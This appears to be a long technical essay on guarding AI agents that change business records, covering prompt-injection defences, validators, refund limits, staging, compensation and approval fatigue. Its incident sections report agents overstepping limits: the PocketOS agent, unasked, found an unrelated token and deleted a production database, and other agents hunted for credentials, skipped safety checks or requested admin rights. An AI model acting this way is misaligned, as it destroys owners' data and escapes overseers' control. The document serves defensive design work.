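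DRIFT and GAAP are both partial answers. In GAAP, a program can send chosen results back to the model, which then writes a new program, and the results keep their labels. GAAP did 10% worse than an unprotected agent on the AgentDyn tasks. It can let outside text influence the next program because it is only designed to prevent disclosures, so the retailer couldn't rely on it to stop an injected instruction from issuing refunds.

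Some of GAAP's failures still came from planning too early. In one task, the program had the quarantined model find the latest password-reset email. The model picked one from a suspicious sender, and the program used it without checking it. In another, the program included an instruction never to retry the checkout, so the agent gave up when the shop required a one-time code and a second attempt.

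Planning in advance may reduce performance less with better models, but the evidence is mixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL generally reduced the performance of stronger models less. Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6-Sol than with the older GPT-5, and they used GPT-5 for their comparison.

### Labels that spread and policies that someone must write

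Every result inherits the labels of the values used to produce it, so restrictions accumulate. A reply to a customer might draw on her ticket, her order, a courier's message and an internal note. If each has its own restrictions, there may be nobody who is allowed to receive the reply.

GAAP limits how far labels spread by letting the program choose which results go back to the model. People can also write tool descriptions that specify which data a response can contain. For example, a food-ordering service will return the list of dishes but never the password, so the response doesn't need the password's label. Stanley and colleagues found no failures caused by labels spreading too far, but they checked only 20 tasks. SEAgent clears its graph and the agent's context after each request, then restores only the earlier messages that seem relevant to the next one.

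Someone also has to write the policies. SEAgent comes with four general rules, and a language model proposes the labels for people to correct. GAAP starts with no permissions and adds them based on the user's answers. Over 100 tasks, it asked an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it couldn't save the answers. One early task required 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them. Even with saved answers, that many questions is a lot for a support team with thousands of tickets a day. Stanley and colleagues say the tool descriptions take minutes to write for each server, and they hope volunteers will maintain a public library of them.

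### False data that contains no instruction

A customer can get $80 without prompt injection by falsely claiming that both lamps arrived broken. The ticket contains no instruction for a filter to find, the program runs as planned, and the quarantined model correctly reports her claim. The labels show that the claim came from her, but not whether it is true.

Jing and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that retrieve documents, where an attacker plants false evidence instead of commands. They point to research on tracing the origin of evidence and on choosing more trustworthy sources. These methods help the retailer only if it has a second source, such as a photo of the lamps or a damage report from the courier.

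When many records bear on a decision, the agent can combine them so that no single record distorts the result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model read each document and then merging the answers with ordinary code. If the retailer wanted to know whether a lamp often arrives broken, one false ticket among hundreds would make little difference. But a refund usually depends on one customer's account of one order, so the retailer has to decide how much it will pay out on that customer's word alone and check the request against that limit before the refund becomes final.

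## How can a proposed change be checked before it becomes final?

To enforce such a limit, the retailer can let the agent propose a refund and have an ordinary program decide whether to issue it. Businesses have long controlled their employees in a similar way. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had focused on protecting military secrets and neglected keeping business records correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises the policy they proposed as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

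In a well-formed transaction, people change important data only by running a procedure that somebody has certified to keep the records correct. A clerk can't edit an account balance directly, but can run a procedure that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a fraud alone. For example, one employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third authorises the payment. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

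In the retailer's case, the refund service is the certified procedure, and the support agent may only send it requests. If a coding agent maintains the service, a person has to review the agent's changes, or one piece of injected text could lead it to loosen the refund rules. A second copy of the model is a poor substitute for that person, because text that misled the first copy may mislead the second. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Salesforce engineers Sharma and Hegde describe trying reviewer agents on changes to the company's computing infrastructure. The reviewers caught some mistakes but couldn't provide the guarantees that production needed, so the team relied on builds, validation scripts and other deterministic checks instead.

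The O'Reilly article compares this arrangement to an operating system, where programs run in "user space" and can write a file or open a network connection only through the kernel, the privileged core. In the article's design, the agent runs in user space and a validator acts as the kernel. The comparison accurately describes who has the authority to make changes, but the retailer has to write its own refund rules and keep them up to date, whereas a kernel comes with its rules already written.

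### A refund in seven steps

Suppose the agent has read ticket 881 and decided that one lamp arrived broken.

1. **Proposal.** The model outputs a request with fixed fields: the action, the order number and the broken items. The refund service rejects any field it doesn't recognise, such as an invented "force" option.
2. **Identity.** The service checks that the request comes from the support agent's session. It takes the customer's identity from her login token and confirms that the order is hers.
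3. **Business rules.** The service looks up the lamp's price and the card she used. It checks that the order is recent enough for a refund and that $40 is below the amount that needs staff approval.
4. **Fresh read.** The service opens a transaction, locks the order so that nobody else can change it, and reads it again. If a colleague has refunded the lamp since the agent looked, the service rejects the request.
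5. **Duplicate check.** The service computes a key for the request and looks for it among the keys of earlier refunds. If it finds a match, it returns the earlier result and makes no new refund.
6. **Commit.** In the same transaction, the service records the refund, the key and an instruction to pay $40. After the commit, another program sends the instruction to the payment company, along with the key, so that a repeated message doesn't cause a second payment.
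7. **Log.** The service stores the proposal, the version of the rules, the state of the order and the outcome, and later adds the payment company's receipt. It logs rejected proposals too.

The O'Reilly article computes the key in step 5 as a hash, a short fingerprint that is practically unique to its input:

**Key = SHA256(flow number + step number + parameters)**

The flow number identifies the whole decision, here the handling of ticket 881, and the parameters are the order number and the items. The formula deliberately leaves out conditions at the time of the decision. Suppose a trading agent orders 10 units of a currency, loses its connection, and tries again ten seconds later at a slightly different price. If the key depended on the price, the retry would get a new key, and the agent would buy 20 units. The harness has to assign the flow and step numbers, because a model that made up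 a new number for each attempt would defeat the check, though for refunds the fresh read would still show that the lamp had been paid for.

The article's trading example allows some change between the agent's original data and the fresh read. It aborts an order if the price has moved more than 2% or the agent's information is more than 30 seconds old. Such a tolerance makes no sense when checking whether somebody has already refunded a lamp.

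The weakest rule in the article's sample contract requires the agent to report at least 85% confidence in its decision. The model supplies that figure itself, so an injected instruction could make it report 99%. According to the article, validation adds delay and reduces throughput, but a 200-millisecond check is a minor drawback compared with a duplicate $50,000 order.

### What the checks catch

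Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks of this kind on a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The airline's policy exists only as a document for the model to read, and the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the tasks that the small model GPT-4o-mini failed, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the conversation would have looked successful to an operator reading the transcript.

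The researchers added four short programs that checked each proposed change against the current database before allowing it. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs produced nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. The checks helped because a forbidden change ruined the task, and blocking it gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. People usually expect safety checks to reduce performance. In one task, however, the agent ran into the same rejection repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

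The checks varied widely in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage check blocked 42 requests, 40 of which were legitimate. A retailer should therefore test each rule separately against past cases. Reddy and colleagues also tried similar checks in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, and found no benefit. This is a reason for the retailer to put its rules inside the refund service. The researchers let a change through whenever a check crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. A refund service should instead send the request to a person.

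Checks that scan text are cruder than checks on fixed fields. *ASCEND* (2026) describes agents that submit jobs to scientific computing clusters through a validator. In a test with 30 deliberate violations, the validator rejected 29 and held one for approval. It also denied 3 of 14 legitimate requests because it couldn't distinguish a forbidden command from a comment warning against that command. The agent could also reach the cluster's scheduler without going through the validator, so the test provides little evidence about the whole system. The retailer's check could be bypassed in the same way if its agent's account could write to the refunds table directly.

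### A hundred refunds of $49

Suppose the service pays any refund of up to $50 without human approval. An attacker with a hundred customer accounts uses each one to buy something for $49, then claims that everything arrived broken. Each request is within the limit, but together the refunds cost the retailer $4,900.

The retailer therefore also needs a cumulative limit, say $1,000 a day for all unreviewed refunds. Twenty refunds of $49 come to $980, and the service holds the next one for a person to review because it would bring the total to $1,029. Honest customers who ask for refunds later that day also have to wait, so an attacker can still cause delays, but the loss stays below $1,000 a day.

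A cumulative limit requires the service to keep a record of earlier refunds, and to check and update the total in the same transaction as the refund. Otherwise, if two $49 requests arrive at about the same time when the total is $940, both could be approved. Each check would calculate a new total of $989, which is within the limit, but the two refunds would bring the total to $1,038, which exceeds it.

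Dakota, a payments company, sets separate limits for each payee and for the agent as a whole. Its documentation warns that software that checks only the payee limits "would schedule straight through the agent's overall limit". Payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made also count against the budget. The retailer should likewise count refunds it has approved but not yet paid out. It also needs both kinds of limit, because an attacker with a hundred accounts could get around a limit for each customer, and one customer could use up the whole day's allowance if only the total were limited.

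Sometimes it's better to limit the number of payments than their value. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, controlled by an attacker, that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves a replacement recipient for each payment in case of a correction, and allows at most one correction. The payer then corrects the 12-unit payment, but the payment system can't yet verify the correction when the money is due.

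A limit on the money going to replacements must be at least 12 units to allow the legitimate correction. The attacker can then misdirect all 24 units by sending 12 to the old recipient and 4 to each of three replacements. If the system instead allows only one payment to a replacement, the attacker can misdirect only 12 + 4 = 16 units. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can do better while still allowing every plan the payer approved, because those 16 units are also part of a legitimate plan in which the payer corrected one of the small payments. The advantage depends on the amounts. It ranged from 2.7% to about 17% in larger tests, and it disappears when all the payments are equal.

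### Holding changes back

Checking each request separately can miss harm that arises from several requests together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a system failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to the staff chat. Each step is normal, but together they may disclose the key.

Cordon holds back the effects of a whole task until it can examine them together. It writes the agent's file changes to a temporary copy, where the agent sees them as if they were real, and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the chat message back to the logs that contained the key. If the task passes the checks, Cordon applies the changes and sends the messages. If not, it discards everything.

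Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky tasks, each of which an unprotected agent had carried out. Imitations of existing defences, such as filters and approval of single tool calls, stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kind of harm that Cordon checks for, so the comparison favours it. In a separate test of 15 failed runs, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work every time. Two standard ways of restoring files with Git left dozens of differences. Cordon can't hold back or undo anything done by a tool that bypasses it.

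Staging also lets a person approve a specific action. In *Soteria* (2026), the system fills in all the details of a proposed call before asking for approval, so the approver sees the actual order and amount. Cordon's approvals apply to one action, one destination and a limited time. Under such a rule, a manager's approval of $40 to the customer's card at noon would not cover $80, or another $40 the next day. Requiring approval for every risky action made Cordon's tasks 23% slower on average, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, but a fixed test policy gave those approvals. A busy manager would take far longer. People also tend to approve without reading when requests are frequent, so the retailer should reserve approval for unusual or expensive refunds.

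Deletion is easy to delay. When the agent deletes an old order, the database can mark the row as deleted and hide it from ordinary queries. A separate program removes marked rows after, say, seven days, and until then staff can restore an order by clearing the mark. The hosting company Railway uses a 48-hour delay. The agent's account must not be able to run the removal program or shorten the delay. Delaying deletion takes extra storage, slows queries (as in the hotel system), and keeps personal data on the server after a customer has asked the retailer to erase it.

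### Undoing what has already happened

Holding everything back isn't always possible. To exchange a broken lamp, the agent might reserve a replacement, book a courier and email the customer. It can't book the courier until the warehouse has confirmed the reservation, so the reservation has to take effect first. For such cases, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga in 1987, a series of short transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction that reverses it. If no courier is available, the system cancels the reservation. Longer sagas normally run their compensations in reverse order.

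A compensation cancels an earlier action but doesn't undo what happened in between. If an agent reserves the last lamp and later releases it, another customer may already have found it out of stock and bought one elsewhere. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. It proposes that companies classify each action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for anything non-compensable.

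Researchers disagree over who should choose the compensation. *SagaLLM* (2025) records each step's inputs, outputs and dependencies, and uses them to reverse failed steps in a suitable order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises *SagaLLM* for having a language model pick the compensating tool and its inputs, since the model can get either wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system in which an undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse. The criticism in *RAC* is persuasive for the retailer, which has so few kinds of change to reverse that a developer can write and test a compensation for each.

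Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with holding back. Their system treats each effect according to whether anything can reverse it.

| Effect | Example | What Atomix does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserving a replacement lamp | Carries it out at once and compensates if the task fails |
| Bufferable | Writing to a local file | Holds it and applies it at the end |
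| Irreversible | Sending an email or transferring money | Holds it and releases it only if the task succeeds |

In one experiment, agents tried to send 500 emails as part of tasks that later failed. Atomix released none, while a system that relied only on sagas released 400, since no compensating action can unsend an email. Restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint let 200 through, because the agent repeated some calls. Two older methods also released none, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled emails as reversible, Atomix released 300, so its protection depends on a developer labelling every tool correctly.

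Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail during simulated customer service work. The agent completed 57% of tasks without stray or duplicate effects when it used Atomix, and 0 to 7% with six other methods. Restoring from a checkpoint reached 53%, not a statistically significant difference from Atomix, but it would still have leaked emails.

A system that holds all effects until the end still has to release the irreversible ones one at a time. If the payment goes out and the email then fails, there is no guaranteed way to return to the starting point. The retailer should send the payment first, because it can retry a failed email, but a customer who has been told her refund is coming will expect the money. Few designs deal with such problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in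 only 27 of 435 works.

### Agentic Transaction

In August 2026, Sun, Wang and Li, three database researchers at Tsinghua University, proposed extending the ACID properties to everything an agent does during a task. Their paper, *Agentic Transaction*, keeps the four names but changes what each covers.

| Property | In a database | In an agentic transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes take effect or none do | Effects become visible only if every required step and check succeeds; otherwise the system undoes or compensates for what it can |
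| Consistency | The result obeys the rules the designers wrote | The result must also fit the task and the evidence, though the steps may differ from run to run |
| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't see one another's unfinished changes | The agents' prompts, memories and working files must not interfere harmfully either |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a failure | The evidence and the information needed for recovery survive too |

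Atomicity becomes a weaker guarantee because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way a database can always undo an unfinished transaction. Consistency changes the most. A database can check exactly whether refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid, but no rule can check whether an analysis fits the question, so Sun and colleagues estimate this instead.

Their test system analyses data in cycles. In each one, the agent explores the data, writes and runs some code, and then validates the result. If validation fails, the system can retry up to twice, and it keeps the failed attempt out of the agent's memory and working files. Validation looks for error messages, asks a language model for criticism, and measures how much the code depends on what the agent found. For this measurement, a small model calculates a confidence score for a piece of code with *n* tokens,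 where *pᵢ* is the probability it gives to the *i*-th token:

**Confidence = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)**

The system calculates the score with and without the agent's findings in the prompt. If the findings barely change the score, the code may be a guess not based on them, so the system tries again.

On 104 data analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gain was only 3.2 percentage points, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. On one group of tasks, results also varied less between runs. Leaving failed attempts in the memory and files lowered the score on that group from 90.0% to 78.3%, which is good evidence for isolating such attempts.

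None of the tasks involved orders or payments. A failed analysis wastes only a little computing time, so it can be retried safely, but a payout can't. The confidence score also can't replace the refund service's rules, because an agent that carefully read a dishonest ticket would still produce a request that depended heavily on its findings.

### Limits that a customer signs

Suppose the customer has her own agent and wants it to buy another lamp while she's at work. The retailer needs to know that she authorised the purchase, and she wants to be sure that the agent can't spend more than she agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification from April 2026, covers purchases made while the user is away.

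1. The customer's agent drafts her limits: one lamp, from this retailer, for at most $45, by Friday. A trusted screen that doesn't use a language model shows them to her and obtains her approval. The signed result is an open mandate. It names the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
2. The agent picks a lamp, and the retailer signs a description of the final purchase.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for exactly that purchase. The mandate contains a hash of the retailer's description, so nobody can attach it to a different purchase.
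4. The retailer and the companies handling the payment check the signatures, the hash and the limits, and return signed receipts that either side can use in a dispute.

AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, even at companies that use language models for everything else. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user limit the amount of a payment, the total budget, and how often and how many times the agent may pay. To enforce a budget, somebody has to keep track of earlier payments, as with the retailer's daily limit. The specification also has a rule against shopping agents reusing a mandate for several purchases. Because it treats those agents as potential attackers, the companies that receive the mandates have to enforce this rule.

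Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, argues that without a shared standard companies will each build their own incompatible way for agents to pay. Even standardised signatures protect only the details of a purchase after signing, not the product listings and messages that led the agent to choose it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found 48 threats to AP2, eight of them serious, and demonstrated attacks covering those eight on a test system because they could find no complete public one. A false listing could persuade the customer's agent to buy a useless lamp for $44 while every signature remained valid.

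The retailer could use the same idea for its own support agent by having a manager sign the daily refund allowance. The refund service would check the signature, and the log would show who authorised the allowance.

### Permitted but wrong

A validator can confirm that a change is well formed and permitted, but it usually can't confirm that the change is the one the customer needed. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives an example from simulated retail work. A customer asks to return an item and receive a different one, which is an exchange, but the agent may file a simple return. The order is eligible for both, so the return would pass an eligibility check.

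*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that a rule strict enough to catch every such mistake may also reject many reasonable choices. Its rule checker examines finished refund cases and flags a refund that skipped the eligibility check, had the wrong amount, involved somebody else's order or repeated an earlier refund. By design, it can't detect that the agent chose the wrong tool. Another check, copied from the benchmark's own definition of a correct case, caught all 50 planted examples of a wrong tool. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent cases that the rule checker had passed, mostly because the agent had referred the customer to staff more than once.

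How much a validator can check depends on where the deciding fact is recorded. In one of the airline tasks, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The database held the true information, and the agent handled the case correctly in all 16 runs with the cancellation check, but in at most one of 16 without it. The retailer can use this kind of check to refuse a refund on a lamp it never shipped.

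Such a check can't catch the mistake if the agent misreads ticket 881 and lists both lamps, because the database doesn't show how many arrived broken. Staff who read the ticket could catch it, but they review only refunds large enough to need their approval.

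## Why do separations weaken once agents are put to work?

Staff can catch a wrong refund only if it reaches them, and the refund service's rules apply only to requests that go through the service. Either condition can stop holding once the agent is in daily use. A colleague might add a tool, leave a password where the agent can read it, or click "always allow" to finish a job. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can undo the original design. PocketOS, a small software company, had a separate staging environment, written safety rules, backups and a hosting provider that normally delayed deletions, but an agent still deleted the company's production database.

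### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts applications. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a Railway employee, Abdelwahab, published *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events, which the AI Incident Database dates to April 24.

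1. The code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential that didn't match.
2. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
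4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway deleted the production volume immediately.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

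The two accounts differ on whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full powers, and that customers can't limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens he describes mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there, so one made for changing production domains might still have allowed the agent to delete production data.

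Crane and Abdelwahab also differ about the backups. Crane says that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, and quotes a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies of every database for disasters. He doesn't say which copy the recovery used, but if Crane is right about the volume, it was probably an offsite one.

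| Separation | Why it didn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Staging environment | The token also worked in production |
| Rules in the prompt against destructive commands | Nothing enforced them |
| Narrower tokens | The token in the file covered the whole account |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | It applied in the dashboard, but not on the older API path that the agent used |
| Volume backups | The same request deleted them or made them look lost |

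The offsite copies survived because the token couldn't reach them.

Railway had built the older API path for deployment scripts, which run commands that an engineer has chosen in advance. Immediate deletion was defensible for those scripts but riskier for an agent that could choose the command itself. On May 1, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours, because "One curl [web request] shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". An agent could still take a database offline, but the owner could recover the data within that time. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

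### Credentials broader than the task

Broad credentials are convenient because they keep working when the task changes. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, a company gives its agent wide access "to reduce friction". A narrow credential takes more effort because somebody has to work out which permissions the task needs and update the credential whenever one is missing.

Sometimes a credential with limited access isn't available. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns customers of Prisma's hosted PostgreSQL service that anyone with a connection password can read and change the whole database, because Prisma can't restrict the password to certain tables or make it read-only. A retailer that used this service would have to keep the password away from the agent and enforce the limits in its own tools.

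A credential can also have more authority than its owner intended. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway's internal systems. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker partly escaped the isolation around a software build and read a credential that Railway had created only for completing builds. The build scheduler accepted the credential as proof of a trusted client, which let the attacker read other builds' records, including some customers' secrets. The attacker then decrypted secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. This was a deliberate attack, not an agent's mistake, but like the PocketOS token, the credential worked where its owner didn't expect it to.

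Agents now create credentials too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked an agent for read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check blocked the attempt. If the retailer lets a coding agent set up accounts for its support agent, a person should compare the permissions it assigns with those requested.

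### Second routes around a guard

Complete mediation, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, requires a check on every route, and companies tend to add routes over time. A service might start with a dashboard, then get an API, a command-line program and an MCP server. A rule that developers put in one doesn't automatically apply to the others. People who only use the dashboard may never find out that another route lacks its protections.

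An agent is much more likely to find a way around a separation because it keeps trying when something fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request. The study adds that this is often useful, for example when the agent finds a way to do the task without sensitive data. It goes wrong when the user objected to the action itself and not just to the agent's proposed method.

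Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log of agents working around obstacles without an attacker involved. One agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. Another reran a deployment command with an option that skipped a safety check after the deployment failed that check. Anthropic now tells its agent not to work around a block, and hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer can add a similar limit to its harness, but the refund service must still refuse a forbidden request however many times the agent tries.

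### Fresher data and permission to write

Suppose the retailer first lets the support agent read only a nightly copy of the orders. Customers complain that it doesn't know about today's deliveries, so the retailer connects it to a replica. Staff get tired of issuing the refunds it recommends, so the retailer gives it the refund tool. A month later, customers want to correct their delivery addresses, so the retailer lets it change those too. Each step solves a real problem, but the retailer may never have assessed the combination of current personal data, text from outsiders and several ways to change records.

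Anthropic describes the same pressure on coding agents. It says a sandbox is safe but needs a lot of maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the host machine "breaks isolation". Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to run migrations against a production database.

Better models add to the pressure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study that found a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. A manager who believes this has a reason to remove restrictions. But the ability to finish longer tasks isn't evidence that an agent will stay within its limits, and Crane's agent was running what Crane considered the best model on the market.

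There are no good figures on how often companies widen an agent's database access after launch. The incidents show what can happen when access is too wide, but not how many companies widen it gradually and how many grant too much from the start.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask the user to approve risky commands, and the evidence on how this safeguard weakens is much better. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also accept most of them.

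Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers to see whether people notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone whose own database was at risk. Anthropic was also using the study to promote an automated alternative. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with people no longer reading the requests.

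Other users avoid approval requests altogether. According to the February study, new users of Claude Code automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the figure at over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. In August Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allowed anything written in Python or another general-purpose language, which in practice means almost any command.

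Standing permissions stay in force after the reason for granting them has passed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and only three said they read them carefully. The group was small and recruited partly through university mailing lists, but their answers are consistent with the larger usage figures.

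*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine no matter what the script contains.

People pay more attention when a request gives them a meaningful choice. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual commands. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offers broader or narrower permissions and reuses earlier answers for similar requests. Participants using it chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% with ordinary requests, and the system handled 41.9% of tool calls without asking again. The retailer's managers would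 probably judge an unusual refund better from one summary than from five requests about its separate steps.

Companies can also replace most of the approval requests. Anthropic has reported that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, but this helps only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. Its newer auto mode uses a model to check risky actions, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, auto mode missed 17%. In most of these misses, the model flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and changes to a production database often fall into that category.

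### Shared connections and missing test environments

A company may also give up separation for speed. Opening a new database connection for each request took the hotel system more than half a second, so the temptation to share open ones is strong. Sharing is safe only if the software resets every setting between requests and the agent can't run its own SQL, and a later change can break either condition.

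Small teams often have no separation in the first place, as Supabase has noted and the Replit deletion showed. Abdelwahab writes that Railway used to serve mostly engineers, while many of its newer users come to it through an agent and have less experience. They may not know that they need a test environment, or how to keep its passwords apart from the production ones.

A test environment takes work to maintain because its data and structure go out of date. If it stops resembling production, developers have a reason to test on the live system. PocketOS had a staging environment, so creating one isn't enough unless its credentials are also separate from production's.

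### How tools combine

Adding a tool also creates new combinations with the tools the agent already has. The support agent has five tools, for reading tickets, looking up orders, looking up customers, issuing refunds and sending email. Data from any of them can end up in any of the other four. The number of such paths from a source to a destination, for *n* tools, is:

**Ordered pairs = n × (n − 1)**

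Five tools form 20 ordered pairs (5 × 4), and 20 tools form 380 (20 × 19). Order matters because passing a customer's address from the look-up tool to the email tool may disclose it, while passing an email receipt to the look-up tool probably won't. Someone has to determine which pairs are harmful, though most aren't.

Agents can combine tools in ways that a review of each tool's code doesn't reveal. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gives the example of one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. Neither calls the other, so an analysis of their code finds no connection, but an agent can write a program with the first and run it with the second. The connection exists only because the model chooses the order of the calls while it works. Data can also pass between tools through a shared database or the prompt.

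*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. Those applications may not be typical of business systems, but the result shows how much a tool-by-tool review can miss.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous combinations of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. The study covered 651 skills that had each passed a safety check. An automatic scan of all 211,575 possible pairs flagged 22.25% of them, for instance because one skill could read files and the other could send data out. After people checked a sample, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks. That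 would be roughly 4% of all pairs, or thousands of risky combinations.

A risky pair does harm only if the model uses it. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted, in all 39 trials, at least part of a chain that downloads and runs a program, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. Switching models can therefore change a company's risk even if it adds no tools. The retailer should choose which combinations to block based on what they make possible, because the next model may not refuse.

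More tools also mean more rules to get right. Suppose each of *M* rules has an independent chance *e* of containing a dangerous mistake:

**Chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − e)ᴹ**

If each rule independently has a 1% chance (*e*) of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18% for 20 rules and 63% for 100. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) found a similar pattern with 114 real tools. Rules written by language models blocked 89% of attacks but left at least one route open, which is all an attacker needs, in 9 of 15 sets of tools.

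Schneider and colleagues propose combining the rules of all the tools before a session starts and applying the strictest. In their default mode, every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. On a test catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, this mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs. A looser mode, which lets less trusted tools handle sensitive data if the data stays inside the organisation, blocked 42.5%.

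Checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose one tool may run in the office or warehouse network, a second in the warehouse or website network, and a third in the office or website network. Any two can run in the same network, but there is no network where all three can run.

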